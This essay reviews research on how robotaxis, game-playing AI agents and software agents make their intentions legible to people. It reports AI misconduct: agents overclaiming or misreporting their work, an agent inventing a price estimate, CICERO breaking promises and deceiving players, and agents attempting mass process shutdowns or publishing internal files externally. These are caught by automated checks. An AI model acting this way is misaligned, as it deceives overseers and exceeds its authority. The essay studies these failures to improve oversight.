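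I would not put much weight on that nine-point difference, because who gave way depended heavily on speed. The vehicle gave way 97% of the time when pedestrians were moving fast and vehicles slowly, while slow pedestrians gave way to faster automated vehicles 74% of the time. If the automated vehicles were more often the faster party, that alone could explain the gap. A sample of dangerous encounters will also miss most people who confidently step out in front of a robotaxi they expect to stop, since the car usually stops without any danger.

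On the other side, one Slashdot reader described a Waymo that sat at a three-way stop for at least five minutes while a crowd walked to a car park, with several cars stuck in the queue. Other readers replied that the Waymo was obeying the law and that the junction needed better traffic control. A human driver might have edged forward until somebody let the car through, but a strictly cautious car can't apply that kind of pressure.

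The clearest examples of people exploiting cautious cars involve other drivers. Drivers can safely learn that a Waymo will wait at a four-way stop, because if they're wrong, they usually only have to brake briefly. A pedestrian who wrongly assumes that a car will stop may be killed, so it makes sense that pedestrians would be slower to take advantage.

### What passengers think of strict driving

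Passengers in China have noticed drivers doing this. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis there, mostly Baidu's Apollo Go service. One said that other drivers dared to cut in front because the car wouldn't compete for a lane, and that nobody in a hurry would choose it. Another said that drivers in Wuhan often didn't yield, so the robotaxi, which followed the rules more strictly, kept braking hard.

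One passenger remembered a robotaxi that stopped for more than 30 minutes, letting others go. Another was in a robotaxi that met a second one at a turn, and neither moved for ten or twenty minutes. His screen showed a message that there was a car ahead, and he assumed the other car was showing the same one. In Millard-Ball's game, a car that always yields at least lets the other party go, but neither can go if both always yield.

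Passengers disagreed about what to do instead. One complained that a robotaxi would drive another kilometre to make a legal U-turn where an ordinary taxi would just turn around. He wanted the cars to bend rules slightly sometimes, but within a clear boundary and only when passengers were safe. Another had ridden with human drivers who sped and rushed through yellow lights, and she found the robotaxi's slow driving reassuring even though it took longer. A third, like Schreiber on the crosswalk, judged the robotaxi by its reputation for caution. He expected it to be well behaved and was "really shocked" when one suddenly cut into another lane.

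All 18 passengers were in their late teens or twenties and had chosen to ride, so they may be more tolerant than the general public. They also get the full benefit of a quicker trip, whereas more assertive driving mostly adds uncertainty for pedestrians. The San Francisco passenger who had avoided Waymos downtown is now happy to take them there, even though she sometimes notices from the back seat how close they pass to other cars.

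### A toddler and a car 13 feet away

On Friday 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing a street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. At about the same moment, a Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the junction. Fisher rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between the car and his daughter. The car stopped about 13 feet away, according to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026).

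Fisher believed that his daughter "could have very easily been killed". Waymo said that its sensors had detected both of them and that the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it. Waymo's account is physically plausible, because a car moving at 10 miles an hour can stop in about 2 metres once it brakes hard, and 13 feet is about 4 metres.

Even if Waymo is right, Fisher had good reason to act. He could see that a stationary car had begun to move, but not whether its software had detected a small child lying on the road. If he thought there was even one chance in a thousand that the car would keep going, waiting was too great a risk. The car signaled that it was yielding to pedestrians, and Fisher seems to have noticed, but he didn't wait to see whether it would yield. The car's movement influenced him more than its signal did, as in the experiments with external displays.

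The car's movement also added unnecessary danger. Fisher put himself in front of a car that, according to Waymo, was never going to hit anyone. If the software had been wrong, he could have been hit too. He would have had no reason to intervene if the car had stayed still until the family finished crossing.

The incident also shows a weakness in starting early behind pedestrians. People who have almost finished crossing usually keep walking, but some fall, drop something or turn back for a child. A car that starts early has to be able to stop for them, and they have to trust that it will. Waymo's cars may well be able to stop, and the company says it is still working on how they communicate their movements.

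The robotaxis also still make cautious stops. Maxwell reports that in August an empty Waymo in Denver suddenly stopped in the middle of a street, and three human-driven vehicles crashed behind it. Police cited one of the drivers for following too closely and didn't blame the Waymo.

### Injuries before and after

Waymo's injury figures don't suggest that assertive driving has made its cars much more dangerous to pedestrians, and a large effect should have appeared by now. In an earlier study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. By the end of March 2026, after more than 220 million miles, the reduction was 93%, according to Waymo (2026). For cyclists, the reduction rose from 82% to 84%.

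The later totals include the earlier miles, so they could hide a recent deterioration, but most of the driving is recent. If the rate for human drivers stayed the same, the reduction over the additional 163 million miles must also have been about 93%. The comparison rules out a large increase in pedestrian injuries, but it is imperfect because Waymo expanded into new areas in the meantime and could have improved its cars' sensors and braking while making them more assertive.

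Other evidence supports this. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, after the change, and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, although it did worse than humans in Austin. The study's data end in 2024, so it confirms that the cars were safe before the change but doesn't cover the period after it.

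Injury figures, like the collision counts for delivery robots, leave out people who stood and waited, so fewer injuries don't mean that the cars are yielding more often. San Francisco residents have complained to the city about close calls involving schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users, according to Maxwell's summary of the CNN investigation. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but complaints can't show how often close calls happen, because most people don't file a complaint.

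Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses, but their bill failed to advance. Even if it had passed, it would probably have missed most of Fowler's encounters, because a car driving past a pedestrian who waits at the edge isn't a near miss. To find out whether assertive driving has made crossing harder, someone would have to stand at the same crosswalks before and after a software update and count how many cars stop.

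## AI players that must cooperate with people in games

In a cooperative game, a person and an AI agent share a goal, and the software records every move. Researchers can therefore compare how well the pair performed with how well the person understood the agent.

Many of the agents in these studies learned by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Self-play produced the programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, where the opponent doesn't need to understand the program's moves. But Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that the other player's mistakes, which help an agent in a competitive game, hurt it in a cooperative one.

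### A hint with a private meaning

Hanabi is a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card placed correctly scores a point, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or spend a token to give a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three wrong plays end the game.

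A yellow hint identifies the partner's yellow cards, but it would be more useful if it also meant "play your newest card". Human players often agree on such meanings before a game, while self-trained agents acquire them by accident. Suppose one copy happens to play its newest card slightly more often after a yellow hint early in training. The other copy then scores better by hinting yellow when that card is playable, so the first copy gains more from playing it after a yellow hint. Eventually both copies rely on the convention. Red would have worked just as well, and agents in another training run might settle on it instead.

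This hint follows the rules, and a copy of the agent expects and understands it, but a partner new to the agent sees only that some cards are yellow.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how badly such conventions transfer to new partners. They trained twelve agents by the same method, varying only the design of the neural network and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one such pair, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

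### Collisions in a shared kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested self-trained agents with people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about two cooks sharing a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points.

One agent in the trial had learned by self-play. Another had trained in a population of three agents, which might have made it more adaptable. A third had trained with a model of a human player, which was itself trained to imitate recordings of people playing together. This model was crude and sometimes got stuck repeating the same move.

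The first two agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves but much worse with a simulated human. Each of sixty people recruited online then played in five kitchens with one of the three agents. Overall, the agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than either of the others. It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two.

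The self-trained agents acted as if people would move the way they did. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on everyone going round in one direction for a given task. People had no preferred direction, so the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the self-trained agent used only the top pot and would stand waiting for soup from it while its human partner was filling the bottom one.

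The differences were smaller with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people had learned to work around the agents. For example, some worked out which way an agent always carried its soup and kept that route clear. This raised the team's score although the agent was no easier to work with, so you can't tell from the score alone which partner adapted.

The result also depends partly on which games are included. The researchers excluded 41 games because the recording was broken or the person wasn't cooperating. Some people had apparently been getting in the agent's way to see what it would do, like the pedestrians who tested Soni and Fox's safety operator. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

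### Training with shuffled colours

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a way to discourage private conventions without using human data. They introduced it with a simple game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Copies of an agent that train together will settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 point every time. An agent from a separate training run may have settled on any of the nine, so two such agents match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do better with the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that strangers can single out, but ordinary self-play would never choose it.

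Other-play finds the 0.9 lever by shuffling the labels of anything interchangeable during training. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so each agent sees its own random recolouring of the cards. One agent's yellow may be the other's green, and a special meaning for yellow stops working. The agent looks for the strategy π that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and φ is a random relabelling.

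Hu and colleagues also gave agents the extra task of predicting whether their own cards were playable, which encouraged the agents to rely on what hints literally reveal.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

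Each addition helped a great deal by itself, and the two together worked best.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an agent trained with both card prediction and other-play, and one with a self-trained agent that had only card prediction. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The second agent had averaged about 21 with separately trained agents of the same design, so its scores with other machines poorly predicted its scores with people. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website.

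Other-play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. Agents can still learn that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", because recolouring doesn't affect that rule. One of Hu and colleagues' agents learned this rule, and an agent from another run might use the same hint for a different card. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can't consistently choose between incompatible strategies that are equally good by its own measure.

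People often communicate with signals that resemble their meaning, such as holding up three fingers to ask for three things. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) designed agents that could exploit such resemblances. The agents learned signals that people could interpret, without using any human data.

### The better score and the preferred partner

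Hu and colleagues measured only scores. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, also asked people what they thought of their partners. Each of 29 participants played three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules that uses common human conventions. Participants were not told which agent they were playing with.

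The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, said they understood it better and felt it understood them better. One participant complained that the other-play agent had ignored several hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

Some people preferred SmartBot even though they scored far lower with it. One participant scored 70 out of a possible 75 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Two others who scored much higher with the other-play agent gave the same answer.

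Experienced players disliked the other-play agent most. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner that plays by unfamiliar conventions, while novices have fewer expectations to violate.

Siu and colleagues call their questions about understanding a measure of legibility, but the questions measure whether people felt they understood the agent. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot experiments tested whether people guessed the goal correctly. Siu and colleagues could have run a similar test by stopping the game after a hint and asking what it meant. Without such a test, they can't rule out that some participants understood the other-play agent better than they thought, as people did with the robot dog's body language.

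A larger study shows that people don't dislike all learned agents. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play with two of eight Hanabi agents. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings. The most basic of these agents takes a hint to mean only what it literally reveals, and more advanced versions assume that their partner plays like the version one level below. A person can follow such an agent from the rules of the game, without learning a private code.

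Scores were again only weakly related to which partners people liked. When an agent that moved at random was excluded, the score a person achieved with an agent accounted for only about 4% of the variation in teamwork ratings.

Participants could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the agent's card plays that they flagged, 43% used a card that the agent's information already showed was unplayable. Such moves were very rare in games between agents, so people seem to notice blunders that hardly affect an average score.

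Siu and colleagues estimate that when an agent discards known playable cards one percentage point more often, its teamwork rating is 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. This estimate is shaky because it extends well beyond the data: apart from the random agent, no agent did this more than about 0.5% of the time.

A good move can also look like a blunder. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Diplodocus, an agent that Meta built for a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages. Early in one game, it moved into one of Austria's home territories. Experienced players would often read that as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position. A player who only wants to win can risk alarming people like this, but a teammate might lose its partner's trust before the move's benefit becomes clear.

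### CICERO's plans and promises

In the full version of Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's agent CICERO played this version, so it had to tell people in words what it intended to do.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that an earlier self-trained agent was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly with several people, because it didn't follow the norms that human allies expected. CICERO's planner therefore balanced the value of a move against how likely people were to make it. In simplified form, the probability it gave to a move *a* was:

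P(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is how often people would make the move, Q(a) is its value, and λ sets how closely the planner sticks to human behaviour. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, but the rarer move is worth 0.1 more. The formula gives the rarer move a probability of 23% when λ is 0.1 and 94% when λ is 0.02.

The researchers labelled messages from human games with the moves that the sender and recipient would probably make if the conversation ended there. They then trained a language model to write messages that fitted those moves. During a game, the planner gave the model CICERO's intended moves and plausible moves for the recipient that would help CICERO. The model turned these into a message, such as a request for support in Bulgaria.

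Experts judged 93% of these messages consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board. Filters removed some of the inconsistent messages and those that would weaken CICERO's position by revealing too much.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league in 2022, and its opponents were not told which player was an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

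Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as largely honest, and it did base its messages about the current turn on moves it intended to make. But it reconsidered its plan every time it sent or received a message, then played the latest version, so it could make a sincere promise and break it a few minutes later. Its messages about future turns were even less reliable because they were based on moves from a model that imitated people, and CICERO's planner might never choose those moves. A car's "giving way" display has the same weakness unless the car is committed to stopping.

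*AI Deception* (2023) rejects the description of CICERO as honest. In one of its examples, CICERO, playing France, conspired with Germany to trick England. Once England believed that CICERO was protecting the North Sea, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between CICERO and people and found CICERO less deceptive than the human players. This is consistent with the examples in *AI Deception*, because people lie a lot in Diplomacy. They also count any agreed move that a player doesn't make as a broken commitment, even if the player honestly changed their mind. That is a reasonable test of whether others can rely on what a player says, but it can't reliably show whether the player meant to deceive.

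CICERO won nearly every game, although it was less persuasive than people and players could reliably tell that it was an AI. Its skill at choosing moves seems to have mattered more than its diplomacy. In 180 further games between copies of CICERO, the most helpful kind of communication gained a player an estimated 0.2 territories, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. The result for communication may not hold for games with people, because copies of CICERO already share a way of predicting one another and so have less need to talk.

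### Language models as partners

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that coordination with people was still a significant open challenge. They built Hanabi agents that imitate people so that researchers could test new partners cheaply. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models at Hanabi and found that a small model with extra training could match the scores of strong reasoning models. But we can't infer from good scores between models that a person could follow their hints.

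Newer trials with people focus more on how partners adapt. *NestRL* (2026) trains Overcooked agents so that one learns to take the initiative while the other waits and follows, and tests the method with 25 people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agent and rate whether each adapted to them, whether it acted consistently and whether it got in their way.

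Language models learn from human writing, so they might already share our conventions. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, using a game with ten ambiguous figures made of geometric shapes. One player described a figure and the other tried to pick it out, then they swapped roles. Each pair went through all ten figures five times.

| Pair | Correct at first | Correct by the end | Words per description by the end |
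|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |

People quickly settled on short names such as "the ice skater". GPT-5 tended to give long descriptions of shapes and often didn't adopt the names its human partners suggested. Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 copies were more likely to reuse the wording of a description that had worked, but GPT-5 didn't show this tendency when describing figures to a person.

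The two copies of GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of all, so the model could form conventions. Like the self-trained Hanabi agents, it formed them much more successfully with a copy of itself than with a person. The researchers ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting in October 2025, and newer models may do better.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) found similar trouble with models that process both images and text. People rated human partners higher than AI partners on every measure of collaboration. When the model gave the descriptions, people rated the improvement in their collaboration at 2.12 out of 5.

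In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. With these instructions, 59% of its partners thought they were playing with a person, compared with 12% under the original instructions. Accuracy rose slightly but remained well below that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models may interpret the figures differently. If so, a name like "leaping dancer" can sound natural to a person and still lead them to choose the wrong figure.

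## Software agents that act for people and alongside them

A Hanabi player knows that someone else is playing, but a person who shares a folder with a software agent may learn that the agent is there only when a file goes missing.

These agents are language models with tools that let them edit files, send messages or use a web browser. Each one works for a user, who gives it instructions and can usually see its plans and messages. But agents do much of their work in places that other people also use, such as a shared calendar, codebase or folder. These bystanders may see only the result.

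People working with a software agent learn less from its actions than a pedestrian learns from a car's. A car takes several seconds to slow down, and people can guess where a robot arm is reaching once it starts to move. When a software agent moves a file to another folder, there is no visible motion from which to predict the result. The agent therefore has to show its intentions in other ways, such as offering a plan before it acts, keeping a running account, pausing before steps that are hard to undo, and doing things in an order people expect.

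### Tidying a shared folder

Suppose a manager asks an agent to tidy his team's folder. Under the team's written policy, file names start with a date, files unedited for 90 days go into an archive, and nobody permanently deletes a file. A colleague is working on a budget in the same folder, and her spreadsheet takes its prices from a price list that nobody has edited for 100 days.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to organise some files. In 40 seconds, it renames 140 files and archives 60 of them. It follows the policy exactly and deletes nothing, but the budget's link to the price list breaks. A colleague who didn't know about the request thinks someone has deleted the list, so she finds an old copy in her email and carries on with last year's prices. The agent accurately tells the manager that it has organised 140 files.

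In a more readable run, the agent first tells everyone who uses the folder what it will move, when, and how they can object. It then creates the archive and moves the oldest drafts into it first, so that anyone who opens the folder can guess what is coming. It works through one project at a time and keeps a list of old and new names at the top of the folder. It moves open files, and the files they depend on, last. When it reaches the price list, it asks the manager whether to make an exception, and it notes in its final report that the list is still in its old place because the budget uses it.

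The second run is better for the colleague, but it breaks the 90-day rule. The agent could have obeyed the rule and still been legible by warning her that the price list was about to move. She would then have known what was coming, although the move still wouldn't have been what she expected of someone tidying up around her. Another drawback of the readable run is that everyone on the team has to read a message about files most of them don't care about.

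### Plans that people edit

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the agent lists its intended steps in ordinary language, the user edits them, and work begins only when the user accepts the plan. The researchers note that a plan written as a computer program could be more flexible but would be harder for users to understand.

Once the agent starts work, the user can watch its browser and read a running account in which each completed step collapses to a single line. If the agent needs a new plan, it asks for approval again. An "action guard" decides when the agent must pause for approval. Developers label each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button might do anything, so a separate language model judges each click.

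Mozannar and colleagues first tested the system with a simulated user, a second language model that had a human-written solution to each task. On 162 research questions, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% alone to 51.9% with this partner. The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, but the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18%, whenever the agent had failed to produce one. The result shows that a well-informed partner helps, but it is little evidence of whether real people can read a plan.

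In a study of Magentic-UI, 12 people used it for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They often edited its plans, usually to add their own preferences, and one said planning together was their favourite part from a safety perspective.

The results of the same tasks were much less encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 of the 31 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts at the aquarium question, the agent failed to find the youth price and made up an estimate. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. A plan to look up the prices and compare them would have seemed sensible, because the mistake came later, when the agent filled a gap that the plan didn't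 cover.

Professional programmers rely on plans even more heavily. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in summer 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers drafted plans with their agents, questioned those plans and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work. When they reviewed the work afterwards, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.

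Relying on an agent's plan is risky because the plan is only evidence of what the agent was going to do. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it a few hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project. Each decision might have looked reasonable in a plan.

People do at least seem to read plans. The AI developer Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a particular action. A plan arrives when the user has just been thinking about the task, and it is written in terms of what they want. Still, someone who rejects a plan may have changed their mind, so the 39% is better evidence that users read plans than that they catch mistakes in them.

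### Approving without reading

The 3% could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

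The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. But neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions, which fits what the company calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Fatigue changes when an agent should pause. Let *p* be the chance that the next step is a mistake, *C* the time the mistake would cost, *q* the chance that the person catches it when asked, and *d* the time it takes to answer. The prompt is worth showing only if:

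p · q · C > d

Suppose answering a prompt takes ten seconds and a mistake wastes an hour. If the reader catches every mistake when asked, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 360. If the reader catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the threshold rises to about 1 in 49, and at 5% it rises to 1 in 18. Each needless prompt also makes the reader less likely to catch the next mistake. In the Magentic-UI study, several people thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval, but they wanted to be asked about payments.

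A prompt can also be too narrow to help. "Move the price list to the archive?" looks harmless unless it mentions the budget. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concerns a more serious version of this problem, in which each of an agent's actions is permissible but together they add up to something forbidden. Its experiment compares four approval screens. Two of them contain identical facts, but one lists the agent's earlier actions by time, while the other links them to their combined consequences.

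Anthropic responded to fatigue by asking people less often. Since August 2026, an automated check has reviewed Claude Code's actions by default for many subscribers, blocking those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers had caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so a tired human reviewer would have added very little.

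The check makes the agent safer but doesn't make its intentions more readable. It would probably let the agent move the price list without telling anyone beforehand, because the move is reversible and stays inside the team's folder.

People tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. This is probably a better use of their attention, but it depends on the running account making unusual things visible. By contrast, most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never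 looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked.

Agents can also ask questions without stopping all their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that asks a question and carries on with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions about routine matters but waits on consequential ones. That would suit the folder well, as long as the model recognised which matters were consequential, but the manager sees even archiving an old price list as routine.

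### Reports that omit the obstacle

An agent's running account of its actions is useful only if it is accurate. One person in the Magentic-UI sessions asked for garlic puffs and fries with the pizza. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the person believed it, but the browser showed only two.

Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the reader has nothing to check. A blocked step is often what other people most need to hear about. If an agent can't archive a contract because someone has locked it, but reports only that "the folder is now organised", the next person will look for the contract in the wrong place, even if the report is accurate about everything it mentions.

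Agents often fail to mention work they haven't done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents sets of files to review and recorded which ones they opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss planted errors. The researchers designed the scenarios to test for this problem, so the rates in everyday work could be quite different.

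One remedy is to make the agent look for gaps before it reports. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which a tool failure, a significant change of plan or an unclear instruction with important consequences triggers a review at the end of the work. A separate review of the results follows any planned task, or any session with ten tool calls or five minutes of work. The agent must then fix the problem, ask the user about it or qualify its conclusion. Tying the review to recorded events is sensible because it doesn't rely on the model to identify which failures are worth mentioning.

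Better displays might help people find the errors themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarizing finished tasks with 12 people. When the agent's answer was wrong, people correctly rejected it 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The three groups of tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a process look especially reasonable because it doesn't show how well the agent carried out each step.

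The researchers then built a display around the requirements and assumptions, linked each one to the relevant part of the log and tested it on 12 new people. Those who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the display and the log, so the small improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log.

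The display had green ticks beside the requirements the agent judged it had met, including some it hadn't. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few people, but the ticks may well have had the same effect as the false yielding light in the Leeds simulator. The agent's stated assumptions seem more useful to readers. For example, "I assumed that you don't live in Washington State" lets someone buying aquarium tickets see what to check.

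### Rules, judgement and a note from a colleague

Anyone who knew the archive policy could easily predict the agent's behaviour, but the policy also caused the trouble with the budget. Developers face the same trade-off when they decide how a model should behave in general. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution", a document it uses in training to describe the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the company replaced a list of standalone principles with reasons because a model that understands the reasons should cope better with new situations. It kept fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases, where they make behaviour "more predictable, transparent, and testable".

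*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules let people know in advance what a model will do, make violations easier to identify and make the model harder to manipulate, but can turn out badly in situations that nobody foresaw. The document generally favours judgement. It favours rules when mistakes would be severe enough to make predictability critical, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

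By this reasoning, "never permanently delete a file without asking" should be a fixed rule and "archive everything after 90 days" should not. An agent with good judgement would see that the budget needs the price list, but the colleague can't count on that. She would have to guess how the agent will weigh her convenience against the manager's instruction, and a new model might weigh them differently.

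The constitution's fixed rules won't help her, because they concern extreme cases such as assisting a bioweapons attack. In ordinary work, the predictable limits come from rules set for the particular task or tool. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

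The colleague also has less authority over the agent than she might think. The constitution distinguishes between a model's "principals", whose instructions it should follow within limits, and everyone else. She isn't a principal, although the model should still consider her interests. If she leaves a note in the folder saying "please don't move the price list", the model should treat it as information, not as a command. Otherwise, anyone who could put text in front of an agent could take control of it. But this leaves her in a position a little like that of the family who waved at the self-driving car. If the manager wants the agent to follow such notes, he has to tell it so in advance.

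Judgement also makes faults harder to recognise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter objects that if a system has complicated goals, people can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. An agent that leaves a file where the policy forbids it might be showing good sense or malfunctioning, and a colleague can't tell which from the file alone. Yuval Shany is more positive in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He points out that the document's ranked priorities and many examples help people interpret the model's decisions. These may help someone investigating a decision, but the colleague who finds the file needs a sentence next to it explaining why it is still there.

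### How far the comparison with traffic goes

An agent that has gone quiet might be working, waiting for an answer or stuck, which is the same halting problem found on the road. Magentic-UI shows its user a red dot when a task needs input, and most people in the study understood it, though two found it confusing. The colleague wouldn't see the dot. She can't tell from a half-tidied folder whether the agent has finished, so even a line reading "paused until the manager replies" would help.

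Other parts of the comparison don't hold. A car visibly slows down when it brakes, but an agent can write a plan with almost no effort, and the plan doesn't physically constrain what it does next. Like CICERO's promises, a plan can match the agent's intentions when it is written and be out of date a minute later. Software can add the constraint by blocking any step outside the plan that the user accepted. Magentic-UI partly does this by asking for approval when it replans, but some people found that it ignored their edits. The folder's version history is the closest equivalent to braking, because the storage system records each change regardless of what the agent writes about it.

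Speed is a bigger difference. If the colleague glances at the folder about once every twenty minutes, she has roughly a 3% chance of looking during the 40 seconds the agent is working. Spreading the same moves over an hour would raise that to 95%, but she would then have to work in a folder that kept changing. It would be better for the agent to announce the changes, give people time to object and then make them quickly. On larger systems, nobody could step in. Anthropic describes how an automated check stopped an agent inside the company that had tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

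Software has one advantage over traffic because people can often undo what an agent has done. If the colleague can put the price list back in a minute, the agent may reasonably move it without asking, as long as she can easily find out where it went. A list of old and new file names is nearly as useful to her after the move as before it, whereas a pedestrian gets nothing from an explanation that arrives after the car has passed.

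That works only while the change stays inside the folder. In another incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. If the report had been published, the company could have used an accurate log to find it, but not to learn who had already copied it.
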